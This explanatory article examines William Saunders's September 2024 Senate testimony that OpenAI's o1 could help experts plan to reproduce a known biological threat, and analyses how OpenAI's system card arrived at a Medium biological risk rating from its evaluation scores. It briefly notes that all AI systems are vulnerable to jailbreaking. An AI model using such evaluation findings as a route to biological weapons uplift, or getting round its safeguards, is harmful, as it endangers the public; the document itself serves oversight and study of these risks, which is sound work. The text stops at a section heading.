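# William Saunders's September 2024 Senate testimony on OpenAI o1 and biological weapons risk

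## The hearing, the witness and OpenAI's risk scale

On 17 September 2024 William Saunders, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He said in his opening statement that OpenAI's newest model, o1, was the first AI system to show steps towards biological weapons risk. OpenAI had released o1 five days earlier with a report on its safety tests, in which the company rated the model's biological risk as Medium, the second-lowest of four levels on its own scale. Saunders repeated the finding behind the rating but did not mention the rating. How much his statement adds to the report depends on what he was in a position to know and what OpenAI meant by Medium.

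### The subcommittee and its witnesses

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It handles legal questions about technology and social media platforms, including online privacy and the effects of new technologies on civil rights. In 2024 its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, was Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The two had worked together on AI since May 2023, when they heard testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A hearing on principles for regulation followed that July (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). The September 2024 hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published by Blumenthal's office.

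The senators had also drawn up an outline for AI law, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It called for licensing for companies that develop high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, transparency requirements and legal liability for harm. At the hearing, Blumenthal told his colleagues that he hoped to have the text of a bill soon.

"Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" opened at 2 p.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Its premise was that the subcommittee had heard enough from executives and should compare their assurances with accounts from company insiders. According to Hendrix's lightly edited *Transcript* (2024), Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying, and that the new witnesses had less reason to give an optimistic account. Blumenthal recalled Altman sitting in his office and assuring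 him that there would be safeguards and red teams (groups that attack a system to find its faults).

The press-release service Public (2024) carried the announcement of the hearing on 12 September, the day OpenAI released o1. The senators had therefore chosen the subject and the witnesses before anyone could have had time to study the o1 results, so the hearing was not a response to them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses:

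- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre;
- Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google AI, who by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face and appeared in a personal capacity;
- William Saunders, "Former Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI;
- David Evan Harris, an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023.

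Blumenthal said all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns, but that description fits Toner poorly because she was never an OpenAI employee. She sat on the company's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023 while working full-time at Georgetown. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee, correctly describes her as a former board member. Her role affected what she could report. *Written testimony* (Toner, 2024) is about the gap between how people inside the leading AI companies talk and how the public talks about them, and when senators questioned her, she spoke about board-level oversight. Saunders was the only witness who had done technical work at OpenAI.

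Biological weapons took up a small part of the afternoon hearing. The senators asked about election deepfakes, sexual images of children, payment for journalists, privacy law and competition with China. All four witnesses testified under oath. They gave shortened versions of their statements aloud, and Blumenthal entered the full written versions into the record, so Saunders's testimony exists in both written and spoken form.

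### Saunders at OpenAI

Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and at Ought, a machine learning research organisation, before joining OpenAI, according to *William Saunders*, an undated staff page from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models. He spent three years at OpenAI, from 2021 to 2024, on the Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The Superalignment team was assigned to solve this problem for systems that might be more capable than the people supervising them.

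Saunders summarized his work in a post on the forum LessWrong, under the name William_S. He began with scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check unaided, and helped develop a technique in which one language model writes critiques of another's mistakes. He then worked on using language models to explain the features inside other language models. OpenAI promoted him to manage a team of four, whose research led to an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. None of this work was in biology, and he mentions no part in testing models for weapons risk. His expertise concerned whether people can understand and control AI systems, and how seriously OpenAI took that question.

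He resigned on 15 February 2024. *Written Testimony* (Saunders, 2024) explains that he had lost faith that OpenAI would by itself make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* (Tangermann) reports that he had earlier said on a podcast that he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". By the time of the hearing, the Superalignment team no longer existed. He told the senators that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

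Between the resignation and the hearing he put his name to an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously, and three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Whistleblowers Blog counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the signatories and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

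1. to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk;
2. to set up an anonymous channel through which staff can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
4. to refrain from retaliating against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other routes have failed.

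Saunders attached the full letter to his written testimony.

Whether Saunders is a whistleblower depends on the definition. Blumenthal called the witnesses "insiders who have the courage to come forward", and the hearing's title also used the word "insiders". In law, a whistleblower is usually someone who reports illegal conduct. The letter's signatories complained that ordinary protections cover little beyond such reports, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. Toner told the senators that, with so few rules on AI, an employee with a serious concern may have no violation to report. Saunders accused OpenAI of poor judgement and weak preparation, neither of which is illegal.

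The word "whistleblower" fits Saunders well enough in its everyday sense of a person who makes public what he saw go wrong at his employer. He testified, for instance, that for long periods security flaws would have let him and hundreds of other staff bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models. He knew this first-hand, whereas his remark about o1 concerned a finding OpenAI had already published, and he had left the company almost seven months before the model's release.

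### The model and its system card

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to train the o1 models to work through a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. On 12 September 2024 the company released o1-preview, an early form of the main model, and o1-mini, which was faster and particularly good at coding. The full o1 came in December, when OpenAI (2024) revised its safety report to cover it. Statements about "o1" at the September hearing can therefore refer only to o1-preview and o1-mini.

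The safety report is a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the safety tests and their results. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) covers everyday matters such as refusals of harmful requests, invented facts and social bias. It also describes the work of outside testers, who had access to successive versions of the models from early August. In a separate part on catastrophic risk, OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework.

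### How the Preparedness Framework worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, was a voluntary company policy for tracking risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (the ability to act, acquire resources or improve itself without human help) and CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each category it defined four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. The CBRN definitions were these:

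| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks or a search engine | Little changes, since those resources already exist |
| Medium | Meaningfully improve the ability of existing experts to create a known threat | Experts may learn critical details faster, but they already have the expertise, and a reputation to lose |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help a person with basic training to create a threat | Many more people could do it; even a weak new threat points to worse ones |
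| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or help anyone at all to create a known one, or carry out the whole production cycle through connected equipment without human intervention | Millions of deaths become possible |

A model's rating on this scale rises the less training its user needs and the newer or more dangerous the threat is. The distinction between Medium and High most relevant to o1 depends on whether the model helps existing experts or people with, in OpenAI's example, an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI gave a rough figure for Medium in cybersecurity, such as more than twofold time savings on key tasks, but its CBRN definitions refer to "meaningfully improved assistance" without a number. OpenAI called its levels and thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

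OpenAI rated each model twice on the scale. The pre-mitigation rating measures what a model can do before any safeguards are added. For this rating, OpenAI planned to test versions prepared for the misuse in question, to see the worst known case. For o1, the pre-mitigation models were research versions without the release candidates' extra safety training. The post-mitigation rating comes from the same tests with safeguards in place. A gap between the two ratings would show how much the safeguards achieve. For example, a model that can explain a dangerous procedure but reliably refuses to do so with safeguards in place could be rated High before mitigation and Medium after.

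Three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines, determined the consequences of a rating. If a model was rated High before mitigation, the company had to harden its security against theft of the model. Only models rated Medium or below after mitigation were eligible for deployment, the framework's term for any external release. Only models rated High or below after mitigation could be developed further.

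Medium was therefore the highest rating that still allowed release. A post-mitigation rating of High in any one category would have held o1 back until OpenAI had reduced the risk, although the company noted that restricting access to trusted parties might count as doing so. Under the 2023 rules, moving from Low to Medium triggered none of the three baselines, so a Medium rating placed no additional obligations on OpenAI.

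OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, rated both pre-mitigation o1 models Medium overall, with Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for the other two categories. It gave the post-mitigation models the same ratings "to err on the side of caution". The models were already under the limit for release without the safety training, so their release did not depend on it.

OpenAI also made the decision itself. A Preparedness team ran the tests, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, and the chief executive or his designee decided. The board could reverse a decision, but the advisory group, whose members were appointed by company leadership, could not block one. The framework did provide for independent third-party audits, at intervals set by the advisory group. Toner told the senators that she thought the idea behind the framework was good, but that people had raised concerns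 about how well OpenAI was able to comply with it. She also worried about the influence of the Preparedness team, whose first head the company had moved to another role. Asked about criticisms made by his former manager, Jan Leike, Saunders said that OpenAI was not ready for "high risk models under the preparedness framework", such as systems that could start to help novices make biological weapons.

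OpenAI kept the deployment rule after the hearing and restated it in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The company has since replaced the 2023 beta version with a revised edition, the *Preparedness Framework*, but the beta version governed the September 2024 ratings.

### From the resignation to the hearing

- **15 February 2024:** Saunders resigned from OpenAI.
- **14 May 2024:** Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, announced his resignation right after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had announced his own departure. Fortune (2024) placed both in a line of exits that already included Saunders.
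- **17 May 2024:** Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's priorities reached the press through Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.
- **4 June 2024:** Saunders and twelve others published the Right to Warn letter.
- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini with their system card. On the same day Blumenthal and Hawley announced the hearing.
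- **17 September 2024:** Saunders testified.

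## Establishing what was said about o1

Saunders's remarks about o1 exist in two texts, the statement he prepared for the subcommittee and the transcript that Hendrix published the next day. The statement opens with a short speech headed "Oral Testimony", which he delivered almost word for word, so a reader can check either text against the other.

### Prepared and spoken wording

Small differences run through the opening statement:

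| Prepared text | Transcript |
|---|---|
| "GPT-o1" | "GPT-01" |
| AGI "could also cause the risk of catastrophic harm" | AGI "could also cause catastrophic harm" |
| OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" | OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" |
| "hundreds of other engineers" could have stolen models | "hundreds of other employees" could have stolen models |
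| incentives favour "rapid development" | incentives favour "rapid deployment" |
| "the public and the scientific community must be involved" | "the public must be involved" |

At least one of these changes was Saunders's own, because TechTarget, a trade publication, also quoted him as saying "rapid deployment". Others are probably transcription errors. The transcript has a zero instead of the letter o in the model's name, and it apparently has "notify apps" in place of "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, in Blumenthal's opening remarks.

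Punctuation could also change the meaning. In the prepared text, Saunders wrote that OpenAI did not prioritise internal security, then began a new sentence with "When I was at OpenAI". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) attached those words to the earlier sentence, which limits the charge to his own time at the company. The sentence about biological risk differs between the two texts by only one comma, which does not change its meaning.

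### The sentence on biological risk

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's new AI system "is the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". His reason was that "it is capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat".

Saunders had mentioned o1 a moment earlier as evidence of how fast the field was moving. In high school he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he said o1 had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He said significant gaps remained, but thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years.

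The biological claim comes in the middle of the next paragraph, which starts with AGI and the harm it might do. Saunders warned that AGI systems could conduct cyberattacks by themselves or help to create "novel biological weapons". The sentence on o1 that follows is about a known threat and helping experts with planning. The phrase "steps towards" connects the two and presents o1 as an early step towards something much worse. A listener who missed the change from "novel" to "known" could easily have thought the warning about AGI described the model OpenAI had just released.

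After the sentence on o1, Saunders said that without rigorous tests, developers might miss "this kind of dangerous capability". He credited OpenAI with pioneering aspects of such testing but accused it of repeatedly putting deployment before rigor, and concluded that it might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. He did not claim that OpenAI had rushed its tests of o1 or should have withheld the model. The model is also an awkward example for his argument, because OpenAI's testing had detected the capability he described.

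Under questioning, Saunders said the haste came about because OpenAI would tell customers it would ship by a certain date, and that date then determined how much safety work it did. He gave no example involving o1. The specific cases came from Toner and concerned other products. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also mentioned concerns inside OpenAI that it had launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event without fully meeting its safety commitments.

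Saunders gave no source for the finding about o1. Neither text contains the word "Medium" or the term "system card", and the prepared statement does not mention the Preparedness Framework. He also did not tell the senators that OpenAI had published the result. Because he was speaking on a panel of insiders, that omission made it easy to mistake a public finding for inside knowledge.

### His answer about High-risk models

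Later in the hearing, Blumenthal read out part of what Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI. Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and he thought it should spend much more effort preparing for the next generation of models. Blumenthal asked all the witnesses whether they agreed, and Saunders answered first.

Saunders took Leike to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models with significant catastrophic risks, "such as high risk models under the preparedness framework". By high risk models he meant "things that could actually start to assist novices in creating biological weapons" or start conducting unprecedented kinds of cyberattack.

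He then described what OpenAI would have to do before it could handle such a model. It would need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model before its developers understood what it could do. It would also need a way to release a system that many people wanted for good purposes but that might sometimes help someone build a biological weapon. This was difficult because of jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to give help that its developer has tried to block. Saunders said that "every AI system today is vulnerable" to it, despite the companies' efforts so far. Finally, OpenAI would have to deal with models that might be smarter than the people supervising them.

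This was the nearest Saunders came to OpenAI's rating scale. The "experts" in his opening statement correspond to Medium on that scale, and the "novices" in this answer correspond to High. Someone who knew the framework could infer from the two statements that he placed o1 below High, but Saunders did not make the connection himself or mention o1 in this answer. His remark about jailbreaking applies to o1 by implication, because OpenAI had already released o1, but he was explaining why a more dangerous model would be hard to release safely.

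The senators might also have missed that Saunders was using the name of a risk level. Blumenthal had used the phrase "high risk AI development" in its ordinary sense when he described the licensing plan in his opening remarks. Saunders's phrase is also in lower case in the transcript.

Towards the end he described the idea behind the framework without naming it. Developers would test their systems for certain dangerous capabilities, and further requirements would apply only once a system reached them. He said that companies were starting to adopt such schemes voluntarily, but that no law enforced them.

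### What the senators asked

In the transcript, no senator asked about o1 or its biological result. Saunders answered questions only from Blumenthal, who asked about Leike's departure, protection for whistleblowers, whether companies reward safety work, whether regulation would hold back innovation, and when AI might become as smart as people. Saunders answered the last question by saying he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. This forecast was about future systems, and he did not base it on o1.

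Several exchanges came close to the subject. Shortly after Saunders spoke about novices and biological weapons, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, addressed him by name and said she was picking up "the point you were just making". She then argued for a federal online privacy law and asked Toner about Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts to train its models.

Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, asked Toner and Mitchell about a recent agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, would share models with the US AI Safety Institute before and after release. The o1 finding had come from the kind of testing the agreement covered, but Padilla asked about the arrangement in general.

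Hawley came closest to asking how OpenAI checks its models. He read out Altman's earlier assurance that the company tests extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether that was accurate. She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. She made her comments on the Preparedness Framework in the same exchange, but neither she nor Hawley mentioned that OpenAI had applied it to a new model the week before.

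In his closing remarks, Blumenthal compared AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to fight them. He used the comparison to argue that every new technology has a downside and that its creators should not be the only ones to oversee it. He did not refer to what Saunders had said.

The senators' silence does not show that they doubted the claim. They had five minutes each per round, some came and went because of a vote and other hearings, and they had brought their own subjects. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, for instance, used his time to ask whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI at all. The result was five days old and took up one sentence of a long afternoon, so it was unlikely to displace those questions.

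### The other witnesses and the official record

Saunders is the only person in the transcript who mentions o1. Toner's written testimony does not mention the model, and it refers to the Preparedness Framework only in a single footnote. The footnote groups the framework with similar policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as voluntary "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if a model has certain capabilities. Her main text is indirectly relevant to the o1 finding because she wrote that the science of measuring AI risks was "extremely immature" and that there was no agreed method for assessing what risks a model poses.

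Mitchell uses the term "system cards" in her written testimony, where she recommends that developers publish model cards and system cards that general audiences can understand. She is not discussing OpenAI's report on o1 there. A keyword search of the hearing documents would find the term in her testimony, not Saunders's.

Saunders may have said more after the hearing. Senators can send witnesses further questions in writing, and the answers normally appear in the printed record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing lists the four written testimonies but no written answers or printed record, though either may exist. The committee did not print its April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes until 2025, but it has already printed a hearing held two months after Saunders testified, *How Bump Stocks and Other Conversion Devices Are Amplifying the Gun Violence* (Senate Judiciary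 Committee, 2025). A volume for 17 September could still appear, and any answers from Saunders in it might mention the rating. The finding that he never used the word "Medium" therefore covers only his prepared statement and Hendrix's transcript.

### How the claim can change in retelling

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined how participants talked about AI in all six of the subcommittee's hearings. She sorted short passages of testimony by theme and looked for ideas that senators adopted from the technology industry. She found that senators' versions "often lose the initial elements of uncertainty and qualification present in industry testimony". Altman, for example, had said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously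 productive uses".

The study is limited as evidence about Saunders. Leach's finding about lost qualifications concerns claims about AI's benefits, one of three beliefs she traced from industry witnesses to senators. The other two were that AI development is inevitable and that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. She chose representative examples rather than counting how often qualifications disappeared, and she quoted nothing from the September 2024 hearing. Saunders appears only in her list of witnesses. No senator repeated his claim about o1, so it did not go through the process she describes.

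Something similar happened at the hearing with predictions about AGI, which suggests that people can drop qualifications from warnings as easily as from promises. Toner wrote that many people inside the leading companies thought they could achieve AGI within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal mentioned the 10 to 20 years but then called one to three years "the latest prediction" before the committee.

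Summaries can also attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. The Princeton CITP account lists biological weapons among the concerns that lawmakers expressed in their questions, but in the transcript only Saunders speaks about them. It credits Harris with an example about credit card fraud that Toner gave. It also presents a passage on third-party testing as the writer's own "key takeaway", though the passage closely follows Saunders's opening statement. The writer attended the hearing, but even a careful person can make these mistakes when working from memory or notes.

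OpenAI rated o1's biological risk Medium. Five days later, Saunders told the Senate about the finding behind that rating, that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, but he did not mention the rating itself. A writer using both sources might wrongly report that he did. An accurate summary would attribute the rating to OpenAI and not to his testimony.

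## How OpenAI arrived at a Medium rating

OpenAI explained o1's biological rating in about five pages of the system card dated 12 September 2024. It concluded that both o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with the "operational planning" needed to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding Saunders passed on to the senators. It also concluded that the models do not enable non-experts to create such a threat. OpenAI used largely different tests for the two conclusions. Its web page for the card now shows the December revision, so checking the September figures requires the original document.

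### From test scores to a risk level

OpenAI relied on judgement to set the rating, rather than a formula that turned scores into a rating. Its Preparedness team used tests, which OpenAI calls indicators, whose results correspond to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and the levels they implied. If a result reached an indicator's threshold, or seemed to be approaching it, the group analysed the data further before deciding whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI published most of the scores and the group's decision, but not the thresholds for the biological tests.

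Without the thresholds, the best available reference point is GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI rated it Low for biological threats in the *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024. The company then included GPT-4o in most of the biological tests of o1, so we can see where the new models improved on a Low-rated one. A large improvement does not prove that o1 crossed a threshold, but a test with no improvement is unlikely to explain why the rating rose.

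The rating covers all CBRN threats, but the tests behind it were biological. OpenAI said it focused on biology because that area of catastrophic risk had the lowest barriers to entry. It also ran several general question sets in biology and chemistry, but left the results out of the card and classed the sets as "contextual", its label for tests that do not inform risk levels.

OpenAI tested several versions of the models. For the written-answer tests, it mainly reported results for the pre-mitigation models. For the multiple-choice tests, it reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. The post-mitigation o1-preview in these tests was a near-final version, and OpenAI noted that the released model did slightly better on several of the tests.

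### Long written questions

Much of the evidence came from a set of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.

OpenAI had used the same five stages in an earlier study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 undergraduates who had taken at least one college biology course, to compare GPT-4 with the internet as a source of help. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, meaning that people did slightly better with it than without it, but considered the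 difference too small to be conclusive.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran another trial with people, randomly assigning experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI reported no such trial for o1. In the o1 version of the long-form test, the models answered the questions themselves, so the results show what the models could write, not how much they improved anyone's performance.

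OpenAI averaged each model's accuracy over 200 trials. Both pre-mitigation o1 models did poorly on ideation but well on the four stages after it, which OpenAI associated with physical success. On those four stages, they often scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. This fits OpenAI's wording about "operational planning", since the models were better at explaining how to carry out a known task than at coming up with one.

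The pre-mitigation o1-preview also graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI compared the model's grading with a trusted biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the grading guide and the automatic grader in response. OpenAI was still using this model to grade the same kind of test a year later, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). By then, versions of the gpt-oss models that OpenAI had trained not to refuse seemed able to handle all five stages, including ideation.

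### Experts compare the answers

The clearest numerical evidence came from 5,575 comparisons made by 44 biology experts whom OpenAI recruited. In each comparison, an evaluator read a model's answer and a human expert's answer to the same long-form question, then judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory.

OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring responses that experts with internet access gave in its earlier GPT-4o evaluations. It also formatted these answers so that differences in style would not give the models an advantage.

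The table shows how often evaluators preferred the pre-mitigation model's answer. A score of 50% would mean the model and the experts were equally matched.

| Judged on | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of carrying out in a laboratory | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

OpenAI described GPT-4o as competitive with the experts on all three measures. Both o1 models clearly beat the experts on accuracy and ease of execution. Evaluators found o1-mini's answers no easier to understand than the experts', but chose its procedures as easier to carry out about four times in five.

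The 72% figure for o1-preview means that an evaluator comparing 100 pairs of answers for accuracy would choose o1-preview's answer in about 72 pairs and the human expert's in about 28. GPT-4o would beat the expert in about 51 or 52. If OpenAI divided the comparisons evenly among the five model versions it tested, each version took part in about 1,115. With that many independent judgements, chance would usually move a result by less than three percentage points, far less than the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the same 44 people made all the judgements.

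The result is good evidence that o1-preview could write more accurate answers to these questions than capable biologists with internet access. Such answers could plausibly help an expert plan a procedure, which is the kind of help the Medium level describes.

The evaluators chose the better of two answers, which could still contain a serious mistake, so the 72% win rate is not the share of answers that were correct. They judged ease of execution by reading, since nobody carried out the procedures. Even a correct answer deals with only part of one stage, while someone making a weapon would have to succeed at every stage and notice when something had gone wrong. A beginner would also lack the evaluators' training to recognise a bad answer. The test therefore supports the claim that o1 can help experts plan, but it cannot show that anyone could use o1 to make a weapon.

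### Six experts use o1-preview for a week

OpenAI also gave six biology experts access to the pre-mitigation o1-preview for a week. They could talk with it at length while answering the long-form questions, which is closer to how a person would use a chatbot than reading a single answer.

All six experts found the model significantly useful beyond what they could get from the internet, and said it sped up their searches. Two said it was significantly helpful in providing information they would not have found online. Two valued it for organising results and explaining technical protocols in plainer language. The experts also reported that its answers were consistently accurate where they could check them against their own knowledge, and that it helped them adapt protocols to new conditions.

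The experts also complained that the model often invented citations and struggled with the details of extremely long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

This exercise comes closest to the definition of Medium, because it involved existing experts using the model for help. It was also very small. OpenAI said the exercise was meant to find out how well experts perform with and without the model, but it published only their opinions and no scores for either condition. The exercise adds some evidence to the comparison of written answers about how the model helped, which was mainly by saving time. Only two of the six experts said the model gave them important information they would otherwise have missed.

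### Multiple-choice tests of laboratory knowledge

OpenAI's results were weaker on tests closer to laboratory work. Two of these tests came from LAB-Bench, a public collection designed to measure how useful AI systems are in ordinary biology research. ProtocolQA covers finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios covers planning and interpreting experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA. The third test, which OpenAI created with Gryphon Scientific, requires practical knowledge about biological threats that specialists rarely write down.

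For each question, OpenAI took the answer that a model gave most often in 32 attempts. OpenAI reported these scores:

| Test | GPT-4o | Pre-mitigation o1-preview | Near-final post-mitigation o1-preview | Pre-mitigation o1-mini | Post-mitigation o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 67.6% |
| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
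| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

On ProtocolQA, the near-final o1-preview scored almost 16 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and the final version reached 81%. OpenAI gave the final score in the text below the chart but did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen it before setting the rating.

Scores did not improve on Cloning Scenarios. The test has only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points, and a score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers while 36.4% means 12. The test is too small to detect a modest improvement, but the scores show no sign of the large one seen on ProtocolQA.

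The low scores on Cloning Scenarios describe the models of September 2024, not a lasting limit. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that AI systems have since scored above the human level on these questions, although they caution that the human scores need careful interpretation. They also note that specialised software makes many of the questions easier to answer.

The third test covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI intended the tacit knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that answering them would require contacting whoever wrote the relevant papers or knowing the right people. Only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. A high score would suggest that a model could supply some of the experience a beginner lacks.

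OpenAI wrote that the pre-mitigation o1-preview and o1-mini did "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o on this test. The differences were 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points, and both post-mitigation models had the same score as GPT-4o. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported 69% for GPT-4o on its tacit knowledge and troubleshooting questions, using the most common of 10 answers instead of 32. A small change in method may therefore affect the score as much as the change of model. OpenAI published no score for human experts, so readers cannot tell whether 70% is good or bad by expert standards.

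### Laboratory errands

OpenAI then tested whether the models could act on their own. It gave them a computer interface and three errands that a human laboratory assistant would normally do, with ten attempts at each. In some runs the models used a web browsing tool built by Ranger, a software testing company.

OpenAI tested the two o1 models on three tasks in a total of six set-ups, making 18 combinations. In 15 of them, the success rate was zero. The near-final o1-preview completed one task in every attempt without the browsing tool and another in one attempt out of ten with it. The post-mitigation o1-mini completed one task in every attempt with the browsing tool. Both pre-mitigation models failed every task.

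The older GPT-4 Turbo did best overall, with success rates of 20% and 100% on two of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet automate biological work of this kind. The uneven scores suggest that success depended heavily on the surrounding software, so the test is a weak measure of how much biology the models knew. The results are still evidence against the idea that o1 could do the work for an inexperienced user.

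### Why Medium and not High

OpenAI did not say which tests supported which part of its conclusion, but its descriptions of the tests make this fairly clear. The long-form questions, the expert comparisons and the week-long exercise all support the claim that o1 helps experts plan. In all three, the models did well on written questions about known threats, and in two, biologists with relevant training judged the models' help.

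OpenAI gave two reasons for treating this help as a limited risk. These experts already have significant expertise, so the model adds less to what they can do. Non-experts, who might gain more, would still need "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". But OpenAI also presented the Medium finding partly as an early warning about later models, because it thought the ability to help experts might be "a leading indicator of future developments".

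The claim about hands-on skills has less direct support. None of the biological evaluations in the card involved a novice using o1 or took place in a laboratory. OpenAI was still developing full laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and used the two LAB-Bench sets as an "early indicator" in the meantime. The flat results on Cloning Scenarios, the small differences in tacit knowledge and the failed errands are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that o1 could not replace practical skill. The ProtocolQA result is less consistent with it, because a beginner would need help finding out why a procedure has failed.

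A sample scorecard in the 2023 framework describes a hypothetical test that would have provided more direct evidence. People with postdoctoral-level training in biology and undergraduates with some biology coursework would write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. If neither group did better with the model, the result would support a rating of Low. The scorecard was only an illustration and did not oblige OpenAI to run these tests, but comparing undergraduates' results with and without the model would have directly addressed the boundary between Medium and High.

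Outside scientists who tried o1 for OpenAI also reported that it was significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological laboratory protocols, according to an appendix to the card. OpenAI summarised these protocols as "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices".

That finding does not directly contradict OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's case for a rating below High depends on the difference between understanding instructions and being able to carry them out, and a novice can understand a clear protocol on paper but lack the skill to perform it. The scientists were also assessing how the model helped with scientific tasks in general, and they found serious weaknesses. Without external software, the model failed at basic steps in designing DNA constructs, and its chemistry protocols left out important safety information. Still, the appendix makes it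 harder to treat o1's help as useful only to experts.

Later ratings are hard to compare with this one because the revised framework has two levels, High and Critical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

### Why safety training did not lower the rating

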